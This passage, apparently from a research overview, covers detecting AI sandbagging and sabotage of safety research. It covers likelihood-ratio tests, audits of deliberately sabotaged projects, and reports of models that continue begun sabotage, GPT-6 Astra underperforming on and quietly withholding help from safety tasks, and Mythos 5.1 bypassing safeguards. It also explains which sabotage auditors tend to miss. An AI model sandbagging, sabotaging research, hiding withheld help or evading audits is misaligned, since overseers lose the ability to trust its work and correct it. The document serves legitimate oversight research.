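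Dyer and colleagues then tried to distinguish these agents from an incompetent one that always takes the safest action. Their likelihood-ratio test uses only the sequence of scores. With a limit of 500, it separated the two almost perfectly, even when the agent expected 10²⁰⁰ unsupervised steps. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless once the agent expected 100 unsupervised steps, because the agent then had to act almost exactly like the incompetent one.

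So a strict limit keeps a model from doing much harm during testing but makes sandbagging harder to recognise. It also fails many harmless models. Given the scores in the simulation, an agent that always took the safest action would still reach the limit of 100 about 55% of the time.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is or that a long unsupervised period may follow. Continued monitoring after release would have a similar effect if the agent expected it, because it would shorten the unsupervised period. Their test assumes the overseer knows both the sandbagger's plan and what honest incompetence looks like. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated agent might foresee the test and sandbag differently.

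### A human saboteur of safety research

Overseers cannot yet study a model known to be a skilled, strategic saboteur, so *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a human expert instead. The expert carried out ten new AI safety projects honestly, then repeated nine of them, aiming to reach a different main conclusion. Three of the nine had two sabotaged versions, so there were 12 in total.

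Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits without knowing which projects were honest. They had 90 minutes of working time per audit, full records of the research, help from AI models and unlimited computing power for checks. Shenoy and colleagues told the auditors that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and explained afterwards what they had missed.

The sabotaged projects contained 33 deliberate flaws. Seventeen were major, meaning that the main conclusion depended on them, and 16 were minor. On average, auditors fully identified a major flaw in 21.1% of audits and a minor flaw in 13.4%. This weakly supports the expectation that large distortions are easier to find. One person created all the flaws, and the minor ones did not add up to the same total distortion as the major ones.

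#### Suspicion without an explanation

The auditors also estimated the probability that each project had been sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues summarise these estimates with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged project gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

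The human auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. A cutoff that flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged projects also flagged 31% of audits of honest ones. Longer audits may have helped a little, since the score was 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.56 after 60.

The best AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.743 and 0.731, although they could not run experiments. They fully identified 25.8% and 31.8% of the flaws, compared with 17.4% for the human auditors. They were probably better than the humans at identifying flaws, but it is less certain that they were better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

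False alarms would be a serious problem in real use. If 1% of projects were sabotaged and the human auditors' error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of the projects they flagged at a cutoff of 50% would be sabotaged, so a developer could not treat a single flag as proof that a model had a hidden goal.

Repeated sabotage would be easier to detect. If the auditors' estimates were normally distributed and independent, the human AUROC of 0.59 would mean that sabotage raises suspicion by 0.32 standard deviations, and GPT-6 Astra's 0.743 would mean 0.92. If a model sabotaged every project, a test that pooled audits of different projects, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would need about 105 human audits to reach 95% power, or about 13 by an auditor as good as GPT-6 Astra. These figures assume an accurate baseline for suspicion of projects without sabotage.

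#### Choosing where to attack

Shenoy and colleagues required their saboteur to attack every assigned project, whereas a real one could choose to attack only when success looked likely. They therefore looked separately at the attacks the saboteur had rated hardest to catch. No human or AI auditor even partially identified any flaw in the two rated hardest. Auditors' general suspicion did not fall, but two attacks are too few to show whether it would in a larger sample.

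The saboteur also had the advantage of knowing the honest result before starting the sabotaged version, which made it easier to choose what to distort. Before six of the projects, researchers predicted the answers to the main questions and were fully right on only 39.8% of them, weighted by importance. AI models did about equally well. Ten attacks had been planned before the saboteur saw the honest results. After seeing them, the saboteur added new major flaws to seven of these attacks, and three used nothing from the plan.

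A wrong prediction can also expose a saboteur. In one project, the saboteur ran an extra check, expecting it to show no important difference. It did show one, which led the auditors to one of the flaws they caught most often.

A model that wanted to reverse one crucial finding might have to run the experiment honestly first, or adjust its plan as results arrived. General underperformance doesn't require predicting the result, because poor work slows research whatever the true answer is. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that overseers can make targeted sabotage harder by repeating important experiments with small changes, since a false result would have to stay believable in every version.

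### What current models have done unprompted

Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Robert Kirk and colleagues tested whether current models would sabotage safety research without being told to. The models did not start any sabotage, but some continued it when the researchers gave them a record of work in which it had already begun. Because the researchers supplied the beginning of the sabotage, the study does not show whether the models would choose many small distortions or a few large ones.

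OpenAI has reported behaviour that looks more spread out. According to Shenoy and colleagues' summary of its November 2026 report, GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model had stated an intention to withhold help. OpenAI also found cases in its own safety research where help was withheld without the user being told.

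The shortfall could come from a hidden goal, but it could also come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which might make it overcautious about safety research that involves dangerous-sounding material. Or the model might dislike a certain kind of work without having any longer-term plan. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like.

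OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, says that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. According to Transformer, the card also states that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

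The two OpenAI results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Counting serious flags can reveal large, recognisable acts, while comparing completion rates can reveal a shortfall spread over many tasks. A single well-chosen act of sabotage could escape both, so OpenAI's finding of a spread-out shortfall does not mean that its model prefers concealment through many small distortions. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 bypassed safeguards to finish users' tasks, which also tells us little about how it would pursue a goal of its own.

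Better tests would change the model's incentives and measure how its behavior changes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests that vary whether the research is relevant to safety, whether it concerns the model being tested or a different one, and whether the model works alone or with a user. If a model underperforms only when the research could lead to its own replacement, self-preservation is a more plausible explanation than a general dislike of safety work.

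To show which pattern a model prefers, a test would also have to offer a similar gain from each and vary how closely each is overseen. An auditor could give the purchasing assistant a simulated year of routine orders and one large contract, then tell it in some runs that nobody will read the contract file and in others that nobody will add up the routine overpayments. A strategic assistant should shift its distortions to where it expects less scrutiny.
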